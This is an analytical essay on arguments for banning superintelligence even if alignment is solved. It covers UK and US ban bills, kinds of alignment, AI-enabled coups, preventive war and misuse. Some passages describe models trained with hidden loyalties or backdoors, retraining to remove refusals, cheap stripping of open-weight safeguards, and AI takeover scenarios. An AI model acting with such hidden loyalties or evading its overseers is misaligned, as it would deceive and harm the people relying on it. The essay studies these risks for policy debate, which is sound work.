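# Arguments for banning superintelligence that hold even if alignment is solved

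## What a ban would forbid, and what granting alignment means

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, including designing better AI. Nobody has built it yet, but several leading AI companies have said they intend to. Since 2025, a growing number of scientists, legislators and campaigners have called for a ban, a legal prohibition on developing superintelligence either permanently or until stated conditions are met.

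The usual argument for banning superintelligence is that nobody knows how to make it reliably do what people want, a problem researchers call alignment, and that a system far more capable than its makers might pursue some other end and kill everyone in the process. For now, we can only suppose that someone will solve this. In a November 2026 letter, the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to the Straits Times article *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

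But suppose someone does solve it. Whether any case for a ban remains depends on what the ban forbids, and on what "solve" means.

### The proposals

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. More than 71,000 people have signed it. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until a broad consensus of scientists expects developers to do it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". Both conditions have to hold, so public buy-in would still be needed even if a breakthrough convinced every expert that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably.

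Solving alignment might not even satisfy the scientific condition. A system that does whatever its owner asks is controllable, but it may not be safe. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI and an early signatory, who wants systems incapable of harming people "whether through misalignment or malicious use". By his standard, a perfectly obedient superintelligence still fails if its owner would use it to harm people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, says in the same release that the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the scientific condition but omits the requirement for public buy-in.

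Besides loss of control, the preamble to the institute's statement cites economic obsolescence and disempowerment, lost freedoms and civil liberties, national security risks, and extinction. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complains in the press release that nobody building these systems has asked humanity whether it agrees, and the institute published a US poll alongside the statement to support this point. The statement doesn't specify who would measure the consensus or how much support counts as buy-in, though a law would have to specify both.

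The first attempt at a law is Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide ban, drafted it. The Future of Life Institute defines superintelligence by comparison with human minds. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* instead defines it as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* gives almost identical wording for the bill that Sobel introduced.

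Under ControlAI's draft, anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops such a system commits an offence that carries up to life in prison. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court must normally order the models destroyed. Deliberately working to automate AI research would carry the same penalties, as would work designed to materially improve certain "precursor skills", such as breaking into computer systems or manipulating people, if an AI can exercise them without meaningful human direction. The ban also binds the Crown, so the government could not build a superintelligence either. The home secretary would have to seek an international agreement to the same effect. (Drafts of such an agreement exist, including one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group.) The draft does not provide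 for lifting the ban under any condition, so that would take another Act of Parliament.

This draft would give little protection to a developer who had solved alignment. It is no defence that the work was "intended to produce benefits of any kind". A court deciding whether someone acted recklessly may give credit for extra precautions, but not for those meant to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than prevent its development, and alignment is a way of managing those risks. The definition is based on what a system can do, not what it is inclined to do, so it would clearly cover an obedient machine that could disable the police on someone's order. The maker of a machine that would always refuse such an order might argue that it "cannot" do the damage. That argument looks weak because the text is about capabilities, though no court has had to consider it.

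ControlAI's founder, Miotti, uses a different definition in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, which he wrote for the public. He describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems "which no human can control". If that were the legal definition, the ban would no longer cover anything once alignment was solved. The bill's wording avoids this problem, whether or not its drafters had aligned systems in mind.

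Sobel's speech is closer to Miotti's article than to the bill. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, he told the Commons that no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and that it would amount to a rogue power "under no one's command". He also appealed to sovereignty, but did not point out that a foreign company's perfectly obedient superintelligence would threaten British sovereignty too.

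The bill has little chance of becoming law. It is a private member's bill, and these seldom pass without the government's help. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day the bill was introduced that ministers would not support it, though they were "exploring" narrower measures. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt the bill a week later, and that the government answered that a ban was not the right approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives 13 November as the date of the second reading, the first full debate, and describes the bill as unlikely to progress much further.

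The American bill is broader. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. Separately, it would pause advanced AI in general until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had safety rules and a review process in place. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the threshold for the pause at 10^25 computing operations in training. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

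The bill's definition of superintelligence changed between its announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders and Casar, included any AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that could easily be modified to do so. One could argue that existing systems already meet this low bar. By 23 September, the press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defined it as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. That is still a much lower bar than far outperforming everyone at nearly everything. Both versions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. As in Britain, neither definition exempts a system because it obeys.

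Sanders and Casar offer some reasons for a ban that would still apply if the control problem were solved, along with many that would not. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sanders' office, the senator objects to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" and wants the American people, and people throughout the world, to determine it. The announcement also raises the threat of new bioweapons. On 23 September, Casar warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", and solving alignment would remove only the second of these dangers.

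Both versions of the bill (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) were in committee in November 2026, according to Landes. Democrats had by then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Common Dreams reported that Sanders was urging the new majority to take up the ban. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the present one ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs. They would also have to overcome opposition from President Trump, who told the UN General Assembly in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

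So the two bills would forbid even an aligned superintelligence, though the people promoting them talk mostly about an unaligned one. Both bills are too broad if loss of control is the only good reason for a ban, so defending their full scope requires arguing for other reasons.

### What "solved" can mean

Burnham's alternative to a ban is an international agreement on four guardrails. The first, according to 10 Downing Street's December 2026 press release *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, is that "AI does what we want", and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. This aim is reasonable but leaves "we" undefined, and "alignment is solved" describes quite different machines depending on who "we" are.

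An AI is operator-aligned if it reliably does what the person or body in charge of it wants, whatever that is. It is value-aligned if it reliably acts on good values and so refuses some orders, even from its operator. It is corrigible if it lets its overseers correct it, retrain it or shut it down. For political purposes, a corrigible system is worth having only if its overseers are lawful institutions, such as courts, a legislature or a regulator, rather than whoever owns the data centre.

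Take a president who is losing in the polls and types: "Help me cancel the election."

If the system is operator-aligned and the president is its operator, it helps, and its superintelligence makes that help very effective. It finds the grounds for an emergency most likely to stand up in court, drafts the decree, and works out which officials to replace first and what to tell each of them. If its operator is the company that built it, the president gets its help only if the company agrees, so the country's election depends on what the company wants.

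A value-aligned system refuses the request and, if its values are good, also refuses a series of smaller, more routine requests that would add up to the same thing. This is the most reassuring of the three answers, provided that the values are good, which somebody had to decide. But a system that can refuse a president for good reasons can also refuse an elected parliament that it believes is mistaken, including one that wants to retrain it.

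A system that is corrigible to lawful institutions doesn't need to judge whether an election should be postponed. Corrigibility determines only what the system does once its overseers object, so it might start on a president's plan to postpone an election and stop when a court told it to. A more careful design would ask the court first. Either way, the system defers to the law as the institutions apply it, and sometimes the law allows a postponement. Britain's Parliament put off a general election year after year during the Second World War. A corrigible system would have helped carry out that decision, while a value-aligned one would have had to judge whether the war justified it. The weakness of corrigibility is that if the president has already packed the court, nobody is left to object.

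Developers could combine these types. A system might obey its operator in ordinary business, refuse to commit a short list of atrocities, and let a regulator shut it down. The pure types are still worth considering separately, because an argument that works against one may not work against another.

"Alignment is solved" might also mean only that a working method exists, or that every developer uses one. Andrea Miotti argues in an essay for Persuasion that even if one brilliant scientist found a solution, without government intervention nothing would stop a different company or country from rushing ahead with a superintelligence that kills everyone. He is right, and this is a good argument for a ban. But it is still an argument about loss of control, caused by a careless developer rather than an ignorant one. To find out whether anything else supports a ban, we have to assume that everyone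 who builds a superintelligence uses a method that works, which is a very generous assumption.

### Four arguments, and what to ask of them

Michael Dickens, who argues for a pause in AI development, uses the term "post-alignment problems" for the grave problems that AI may bring even after alignment is solved. Four arguments for a ban start from these problems.

The argument from power concentration is that whoever controls a superintelligence could gain power that no one else can check or remove. The argument from misuse is that an AI that obeys people will also obey those who want to do serious harm, and give them the means to do it. The argument from gradual disempowerment is that people will lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, even if nobody seizes power. The last argument, from lock-in and lack of consent, is that whatever regime or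 set of values prevails could become practically impossible to reverse, and that the people who would have to live under it never agreed to the change.

All four sound bad. That isn't enough to justify a ban, and the same questions apply to each.

Does the argument survive every sense of alignment? One that works only against operator-aligned systems may be an argument for building value-aligned ones.

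A ban is easier to defend if it prevents permanent harm than if it prevents harm that lasts a decade, because for as long as the ban is in force, it gives up whatever superintelligence would have done for medicine and science. A legislature can also repeal a ban it comes to regret.

Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, does not believe superintelligence is coming. "The risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists," she wrote in a post that Common Dreams quoted in November. If weaker AI is enough for mass surveillance and automated warfare, a law that applies only to superintelligence would come too late to prevent those harms.

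An argument for a ban must also show that weaker measures would not be enough. Sanders and Casar themselves propose federal approval before deployment and the supervised removal of dangerous capabilities from advanced systems. If measures like these could prevent a given harm from an aligned superintelligence, that harm supports licensing rather than a ban.

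## The argument that a few people would hold all the power

People who fear a misaligned superintelligence usually reason that it would be capable enough to overpower humanity. If they are right, a person it reliably obeyed could use it to overpower everyone else, so solving alignment might only change who takes over.

### The alignment dilemma

The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, present this as a dilemma. They use "artificial general intelligence" to mean AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive capacities, and they accept "superintelligence" as another name for it.

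Their case about misaligned AI starts from the premise that a superintelligence could dominate humanity if it tried. A misaligned one has goals that its designers did not intend, and more power and resources would help it achieve almost any goal (this is called instrumental convergence). Such a system would have the means and a reason to take control. They concede that this isn't certain, because extreme power might help a system little more than moderate power would, or its behaviour might come from a jumble of learned habits rather than a plan. They still think the risk is substantial, but anyone who grants that alignment is solved can set this half of the dilemma aside.

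Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an aligned AI would still be powerful enough to dominate humanity, and they doubt that anyone is trustworthy enough to control it. The AI would pursue the goals of the people who control it, so those people could use it to take control of everyone else by force, covertly, or by manipulating populations into accepting them as leaders. Giving several people access doesn't obviously help, because any one of them could try to subjugate the rest.

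Proponents of this argument say that anyone who accepts that a misaligned AI could disempower humanity should also accept that a person in control of an aligned one could do so. The claim about people requires less speculation about motives, because people who want to rule without limits are a familiar problem, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence seizing power for an alien goal. A would-be dictator also needs alignment to work, because they can't carry out a plan with many steps using a system that may deviate from it.

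On aligned AI, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung draw on the philosopher Simon Friederich. In 2023 he argued that a completely aligned system, by definition, tries to do what its operators want, "whatever that is", and that people with a near-monopoly on such systems could have far more power than any present technology provides. If so, the danger would remain even if misalignment were solved permanently, because operators retire, lose elections and change their minds, and the system would serve the new operators or new aims just as well.

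Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think a definition can settle the matter, though. An AI is always aligned with somebody, whom they call the alignment target. If the target is a company's board, the AI gives no weight to anyone else's interests, and there is no limit to how badly those other people might fare. But if the target included every being whose interests matter morally, the AI would be value-aligned, and aligning it would not by itself give anyone the power to oppress others. So they soften the dilemma to a tradeoff. Whether better alignment raises the risk of misuse depends, they argue, on which techniques people use and who gets to use them.

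The argument also depends on whether the AI's goals change when the government's do. An AI is statically aligned with a government if their goals agree today, and dynamically aligned if its goals follow the government's, however those change. A government that turns tyrannical could not rely on an AI with only static alignment, because the AI would still have the old goals. That limits misuse, but because their goals now differ, the government may no longer be able to control the AI at all. An operator-aligned superintelligence is dynamically aligned, so solving alignment in this sense produces the kind of alignment most useful to a tyrant.

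### Techniques that help whoever is in charge

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine current alignment methods and conclude that some of the most influential ones probably make catastrophic misuse easier.

One technique is representation engineering, in which researchers find the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to something like honesty, then insert those patterns to make the model more honest. The same procedure can make the model less honest, or more inclined to seek power. It requires access to the model's internals, so for closed models only the developer, or someone who has stolen or commandeered the model, can do it.

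Another family of methods trains models on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Constitutional AI replaces most of those people with another AI. Developers typically use both methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry that making a model more helpful and honest also makes it more useful to people with bad aims. Training for harmlessness makes it less useful to them, but a small amount of further training can undo this. The inventors of constitutional AI acknowledged that their method would make it easier to train "pernicious systems".

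Corrigibility has a similar drawback. If overseers can correct a system's goals, they can also replace those goals with worse ones. So can anyone who takes the overseers' place, such as a dictator who threatens the engineers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that discussions of alignment often assume fairly harmless people do the training, even though a malevolent government would have strong reasons to take it over.

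Not all safety work raises this problem. Robustness research aims to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual inputs or deliberate attempts to trick it. This doesn't give anyone a new way to choose the behaviour, though a perfectly robust system with bad goals would be hard to redirect. They also see promise in AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is working against its overseers, and in research into goals with clear limits in time and scope. They would like more research that, like this work, reduces the risk of an AI takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over what the AI does.

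They call all of this tentative. They looked at only a handful of methods, and nobody knows which ones engineers would use to align a superintelligence. But their worry about designers doesn't depend much on which method is used. A company that knows how to give a superintelligence good values very probably knows how to give it bad ones too. Unless something prevents the company from retraining the system, it could take one aligned with everybody and align it with the chief executive within days.

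Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that work on alignment may be worth its risks, and they do not conclude that it should stop. They put more hope in governance, because many social measures would reduce the risk of both kinds of takeover. Their examples include outside risk assessments, liability for harm and less racing between developers. They also mention stopping or slowing particularly dangerous kinds of development. Their argument is therefore compatible with a ban, but also with several milder policies.

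### How a few people could take over a country

A person with an obedient superintelligence would still have to seize control of the government. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups for Forethought, a research organisation, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described three ways AI could help someone do this.

The simplest way for a few people to take all the power would be to use AI that is loyal to one leader. A head of state who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to control the streets, officials to process the orders and technicians to keep the electricity running. If AI systems do these jobs and follow the head of state's instructions, the leader no longer has to persuade any of those people. The replacement could happen gradually and for respectable reasons, since each ministry might automate to save money and get work done at night. No one would have to announce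 a coup.

Hidden loyalties are harder to notice. A developer, or one well-placed engineer, could train a model to serve its official users well while secretly serving someone else. An army could buy the model, test it and find that it follows orders, and it would continue to do so until the person it secretly serves told it to do otherwise. If the model also helps design its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention a related possibility, that someone might insert a backdoor during training that controls an AI without the AI being aware of it.

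Solving alignment does not rule out a few people holding all the power, because a perfectly aligned AI could be secretly loyal to someone other than the people who think they are in charge of it. Even if every developer uses an alignment method that works, an army using the AI still has to know whom the AI works for.

Exclusive access to a superintelligence could also give a few people power. A company's leaders might have one in-house for months before anyone else has anything comparable, and could use a version without the restrictions that apply to customers. They could ask it how to break into military networks, which officials to bribe or blackmail, and how to design weapons that nobody is prepared for. They would not need AI in any government job, because they could use the superintelligence to outthink the government from outside.

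Replacing people who could refuse with obedient AI can make a coup more likely to succeed, even if the remaining people are no more willing to take part. To use invented numbers, suppose a coup needs 100 helpers, each of whom independently complies with probability 0.95, and a single refusal is enough to wreck it, perhaps because the person who refuses calls a journalist. The probability that all 100 comply is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI does the work of 95 of them, the plotters need only five people, and the probability that all five comply is 0.95^5, or about 77%.

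This calculation assumes that the helpers decide independently, but real soldiers watch what other soldiers do. In the extreme case where all 100 always make the same choice, they all comply 95% of the time, and replacing most of them with machines makes little difference. The calculation also assumes that a single refusal stops the plot. If the plot could survive up to five refusals, it would go ahead about 62% of the time even with 100 independent helpers. So the effect of automation could be very large or modest, depending on how people influence one another and how many refusals a plot can survive. But mass refusal has stopped coups in the past, and obedient machines would make it less likely in all but the extreme cases.

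This arithmetic doesn't require superintelligence. A competent, obedient machine that can patrol a street or run a tax office would be enough, and a government could buy many of them without breaking a ban on superintelligence. Hidden loyalties don't require superintelligence either. A ban would do more against exclusive access, because the plotters' advantage there comes from having a system that far outperforms everyone who might oppose them.

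### War to stop a rival

A country may also fear that another will build superintelligence first. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon explained how two rational states can go to war even when both would prefer a peaceful deal, because one can't trust the other to keep the deal after the other grows stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

Suppose everything two countries might fight over is worth 100 points. If they fight today, each has an even chance of winning all of it and loses 10 points either way. Each can therefore expect 40 points from a war (half of 100, minus 10). If they split everything evenly without fighting, each gets 50, so peace is better for both.

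Next year, however, one of the countries will have an aligned superintelligence and will win any war with probability 0.95. Its rival could then expect 5 minus 10, a loss of 5 points, from fighting. The rival would rather accept nothing than fight, so the leading country doesn't need to offer it anything. The leading country can promise today that it will still share equally next year, and may mean it, but nothing will hold it to the promise. The rival has to choose between 40 points from war now and roughly none later, so it attacks. Both countries expect 40 points from the war, when each could have had 50 by sharing equally.

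Solving alignment doesn't remove the motive, because the rival still has to worry about what the leading country will do with a superintelligence it can control.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments. One way would be for the AI to enforce the deal itself. An operator-aligned system couldn't do this on its own, since it would help its government break the treaty as readily as keep it. A system built to enforce the treaty whatever its government later wanted might work. But the rival would have to inspect it before the leading country gained its advantage, and would also have to be sure that the leading country hadn't hidden a more obedient copy.

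Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that such a war would happen, though they note that states have fought preventive wars before when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme. Bombing its data centres might work better, but the leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues also see little sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, though they think American talk of a race could provoke it to start.

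Leaders won't keep dismissing superintelligence as science fiction. A president who promises the UN General Assembly that his country will "only encourage superintelligence" is evidently aware of it, and other governments would find it hard to dismiss a country with a working alignment method and a nearly finished system. Rendall and colleagues expect the danger to rise if one side can see that the other's AIs are rapidly improving themselves. They cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for a conflict between the two powers to start.

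Nuclear weapons are a better reason for doubt. If a war today cost each side 80 points instead of 10, the rival would expect to lose 30 points by attacking, and would do better to wait even if it expected to end up with nothing. It might end up with something, because a country that can still destroy its opponent's cities can still bargain. Much then depends on whether a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through. Some analysts fear that it could. But according to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

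Rendall and colleagues are not reassured. They say people who speculate about what a superintelligence could do to a deterrent are like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. That is a fair warning against confidence, including confident pessimism. Their more practical answer is that governments may act on the fear of losing their deterrent even if Fearon is right. AI is harder to count than missiles, and nobody can measure its abilities precisely, so two governments could easily disagree about who is ahead. In a crisis, a state that wrongly believes it is about to lose its deterrent may attack first.

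Some Americans draw the opposite lesson and want their country to win the race. Rendall and colleagues discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead, partly because superintelligence could entrench a totalitarian regime elsewhere. They reply that he has to assume China will not attack first, and that an American monopoly could produce a dictator in America. The second reply matters to anyone who worries about coups, because winning the race would give control of the system to whoever was running the American project.

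The danger of preventive war is a much stronger argument for an international ban than for a national one. If only one country stops, the other becomes the leading country in the example, and the one that stopped has to decide whether to attack it.

### Would many AIs keep each other in check?

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist, investor and science fiction writer, agrees that concentrated power is the greatest risk from AI, but he wants more people to have powerful AI. In an interview in *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) argues that competition between several companies with closed models is already much safer than a single laboratory, and that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make a monopoly even less likely. He would like developers to use their AIs to check one another's.

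His economic argument is that language models lack the network effects that tie people to an operating system. A customer can switch from one model to another at almost no cost, so no company can easily corner the market. He also thinks of AI as an information technology, more like the printing press than a nuclear weapon, and recalls that Pope Alexander VI demanded full control over the presses in 1501, not long before Martin Luther showed what the Church had to fear from them. Naam's family lived under a dictatorship in Egypt, where he was born, and he suspects that controls on AI would themselves help to concentrate power. (Enforcing a ban would certainly take some.)

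Competition between AI companies is a serious objection to the coup argument. A company with exclusive access to superintelligence is dangerous because nobody else has a comparable system. If ten companies have comparable systems, a plotter at one of them faces nine others, and the government can hire any of those nine to check the plotter's AI for hidden loyalties.

But with ten companies, there are also more operators who might try to seize power. Suppose each operator of a superintelligence has a 10% chance of trying. If there is only one operator, and it would certainly succeed, the chance of a takeover is 10%. With ten independent operators, the chance that at least one tries is about 65%, so about nine in ten attempts would have to fail for ten operators to be as safe as one. That many might fail, since the other nine operators would resist, but this depends on how evenly matched the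 operators are and whether it is easier to attack or to defend.

Naam believes that defence wins in the long run, at least in software, but he expects attacks to get worse first because attackers adapt faster. Those few years may be long enough for a coup, and a single successful coup could be permanent. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect AI to favour attackers in other fields too, such as biological weapons. One operator's small lead over the others could also grow quickly if superintelligence speeds up AI research, though some people think espionage would soon erase any lead. The gaps between today's developers are measurable, but they are a poor guide to the gaps between developers whose systems do the research themselves.

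Low switching costs don't rule this out either. They prevent a company from locking in its customers, but a coup doesn't depend on keeping customers. Publishing a model doesn't give everyone equal power, because running a million copies of it takes data centres that most people don't own. A government with soldiers could also take over all ten companies at once. The printing press is a poor comparison because Luther still had to write his theses and persuade people to read them, whereas a superintelligence could write the theses, run the campaign and, with enough robots, do the fighting.

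Naam said he would change his mind if an AI model by itself posed a material risk of extinction. If alignment is solved, no model would pose that risk by itself, so his condition would never be met. But a person could still use a model to take over a country, which is the outcome he fears most. His case therefore depends more on whether plurality protects against such a person than on whether AI is dangerous on its own. Plurality might protect against this if the superintelligences were roughly equal, but no one has explained how to keep them that way.

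### Would a good AI refuse?

Another answer to the coup argument is to build value-aligned AI, which would refuse to take part. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a superintelligence with a firm goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed because it would be far more capable than the people trying to misuse it. In 2023, Friederich drew the related conclusion that liberal democracies should aim for AI that coexists with people without being aligned with any particular operator.

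Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer, has argued for a narrower version called law-following AI, which obeys its operator only within the law, as soldiers and civil servants are supposed to. Its advantage is that nobody needs to settle what good values are. If asked to help cancel an election, the AI would check whether the constitution allows this and refuse if it doesn't.

This would restore some of the refusals that automation removes. In the earlier example, each of the 95 helpers whom AI replaced had only a 5% chance of refusing, but together they provided a 99.2% chance of at least one refusal. If copies of one model do all their work, they will probably all give the same answer, so the model has to refuse with a probability of about 99.2% to offer the same protection. That may be achievable, since a well-built model might refuse far more reliably than the average colonel. But its owner can ask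 it a thousand times in slightly different words and, if it still refuses, retrain it overnight, which no general has ever been able to do with his troops.

So the owner must be unable to retrain the system, or at least unable to do so alone. But if nobody can retrain it, nobody can correct it if its values turn out to be wrong or it interprets the law badly. If a regulator has to approve changes, the system is corrigible to the regulator, and a plotter would have to capture the regulator. That is still harder than giving an order, and capturing several independent bodies would be harder than capturing one.

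Law-following AI is also weak against leaders who can change the law, and they are often the ones best placed to misuse it. A president with a loyal legislature can get an emergency act passed, which the AI would then follow. The AI could refuse to help with steps that are illegal at the time, and that might be enough to stop a sudden coup. It would do less against a patient leader whose lawyers find ways to make each step legal first. It would offer no protection in a country where the dictator's word is already law.

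Companies may also not want to build such an AI, because they want to sell products that do what customers ask. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wonder who would want an assistant that deliberately resists. In practice, customers accept some refusals, and current chatbots turn down harmful requests, even from the people who designed them. But a developer's leaders can use their exclusive access to keep a private version that refuses nothing. A law requiring AI to obey the law would therefore have to cover every copy, including the developer's own and the army's, and inspectors would need to see how each was trained.

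If all that were possible, it would be a strong argument for licensing superintelligence instead of banning it. A supporter of a ban could fairly answer that inspecting every copy of every superintelligence would require inspectors to understand something much cleverer than they are, and that checking whether anyone has built one is easier. The coup argument is much weaker against a value-aligned or law-following superintelligence than against an operator-aligned one, but only if the owner can't remove or get around the refusals.

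### Is a human dictator better than an AI one?

Some people might accept the risk of a human takeover because they expect an AI takeover to be worse. A human dictator would at least want humans to exist, and most dictators have friends and children, enjoy music and food, and would like historians to admire them. A misaligned AI might not care about any of these things. Dictators with a superintelligence could also make everyone rich without giving up anything they care about.

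Davidson, who co-wrote the report on coups, argued in 2025 that a human takeover might nevertheless be worse than an AI takeover. The people who would seize absolute power are likely to be unusually ruthless, and some would be vindictive or enjoy cruelty. An AI would have no grudges from childhood, and its developers will have put much effort into training it to be decent. But if an AI took over anyway, that training would have failed, so the pleasant manners of today's chatbots may be weak evidence of how it would behave.

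It is hard to see how anyone could settle whether rule by the worst people would be better than rule by misaligned AI, since no such AI exists. But the answer matters for alignment research. If human rule would be better, solving alignment is an improvement even if it leads to a dictatorship. If it would be worse, alignment research would have made things worse in the cases that end in dictatorship.

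Whether a human dictator would be better than an AI one matters less when deciding on a ban. Once alignment is solved, a society that decides against a ban accepts some risk of a human dictator in exchange for whatever superintelligence can do for it. Such a dictator could be better than a rogue AI and still far worse than the society's current government.

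## The argument that obedient AI would spread the means of mass destruction

Even a very bad dictator would probably want most people to stay alive, but a doomsday cult might not. The argument from misuse is that a group like this would sooner or later use obedient superintelligence to carry out its plans.

### Why one safe system isn't enough

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the underlying danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the destructive power it would make available, which could kill people whether a human or a machine used it. He thinks ASI might well escape human control, but that people who worry about this are focusing on too narrow a problem.

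Nielsen starts from the claim that any deep understanding of nature is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or ill. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. It is hard to see how anyone could have had the benefits without the knowledge behind the bombs. In a later talk, *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) makes the same point about medicine. Researchers who use modified viruses to treat disease must learn to control how those viruses behave, and people who can make something safer can often make it more dangerous too. He doesn't claim to know whether deeper understanding does more good than harm overall, since that depends on what the laws of nature make possible.

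Nielsen is most afraid of "recipes for ruin", technologies that are cheap and easy to make and could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one. If one exists, human scientists might take centuries to find it or never find it, but a superintelligence might find it quickly. A superintelligence could also help people with little training do what only specialists can do now.

One developer can build a system that refuses to help with weapons, but this doesn't stop another from building one that helps. Armed forces are unlikely to accept an AI that withholds military knowledge, and some open-source developers object to withholding anything. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that alignment would have to work for every superintelligence anyone ever builds, and that Vladimir Putin's idea of a safe system is unlikely to match Nielsen's. Removing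 the safeguards from an open-weight model is also cheap. One group of researchers did it for a few hundred dollars.

Nielsen thinks unrestricted systems will always be easier to build than restricted ones, because understanding reality is a clear goal, while restricting an AI requires people to agree on what it should refuse to do and to keep revising the answer. He therefore calls alignment "intrinsically an unstable situation".

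The argument holds even if alignment is solved, because it doesn't require any developer to make a mistake. If every developer can make a superintelligence do exactly what the developer wants, a hostile government can have one that designs weapons, and it will be as well aligned as everyone else's. The argument fails only if every superintelligence is value-aligned and stays that way.

Nielsen also thinks that alignment research hastens the danger. In 2023 he compared it to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so without that mechanism there would be no nuclear threat. Similarly, few customers would want a chatbot like Microsoft's Tay, which soon learned to use racial slurs after its release in 2016. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to succeed, and its success helped start an expensive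 race towards superintelligence.

It is hard to say how much difference this made. Companies had strong reasons to make their chatbots polite, and if one technique had not existed, they would probably have found another. But this also supports Nielsen's advice that people who want to reduce the risk should do the work that companies won't pay for. He calls most alignment work "market-supplied safety", which companies will pay for anyway.

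In a postscript of June 2025, he says that work includes improving institutions and governance and strengthening defences outside the AI companies. His list also includes "pause or slowdown", but he does not argue for a ban, and his answer to the question of what to do instead of alignment begins "I wish I knew." His argument would support a ban only with the further premise that institutions and defences won't be ready in time without one.

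### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea behind this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We haven't drawn one yet, which he puts down to luck, and we can't put a ball back once we've drawn it.

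Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could have made a bomb from common household materials. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, governments might have closed physics departments, confiscated ordinary objects and raided people's homes, and many cities would still have been destroyed.

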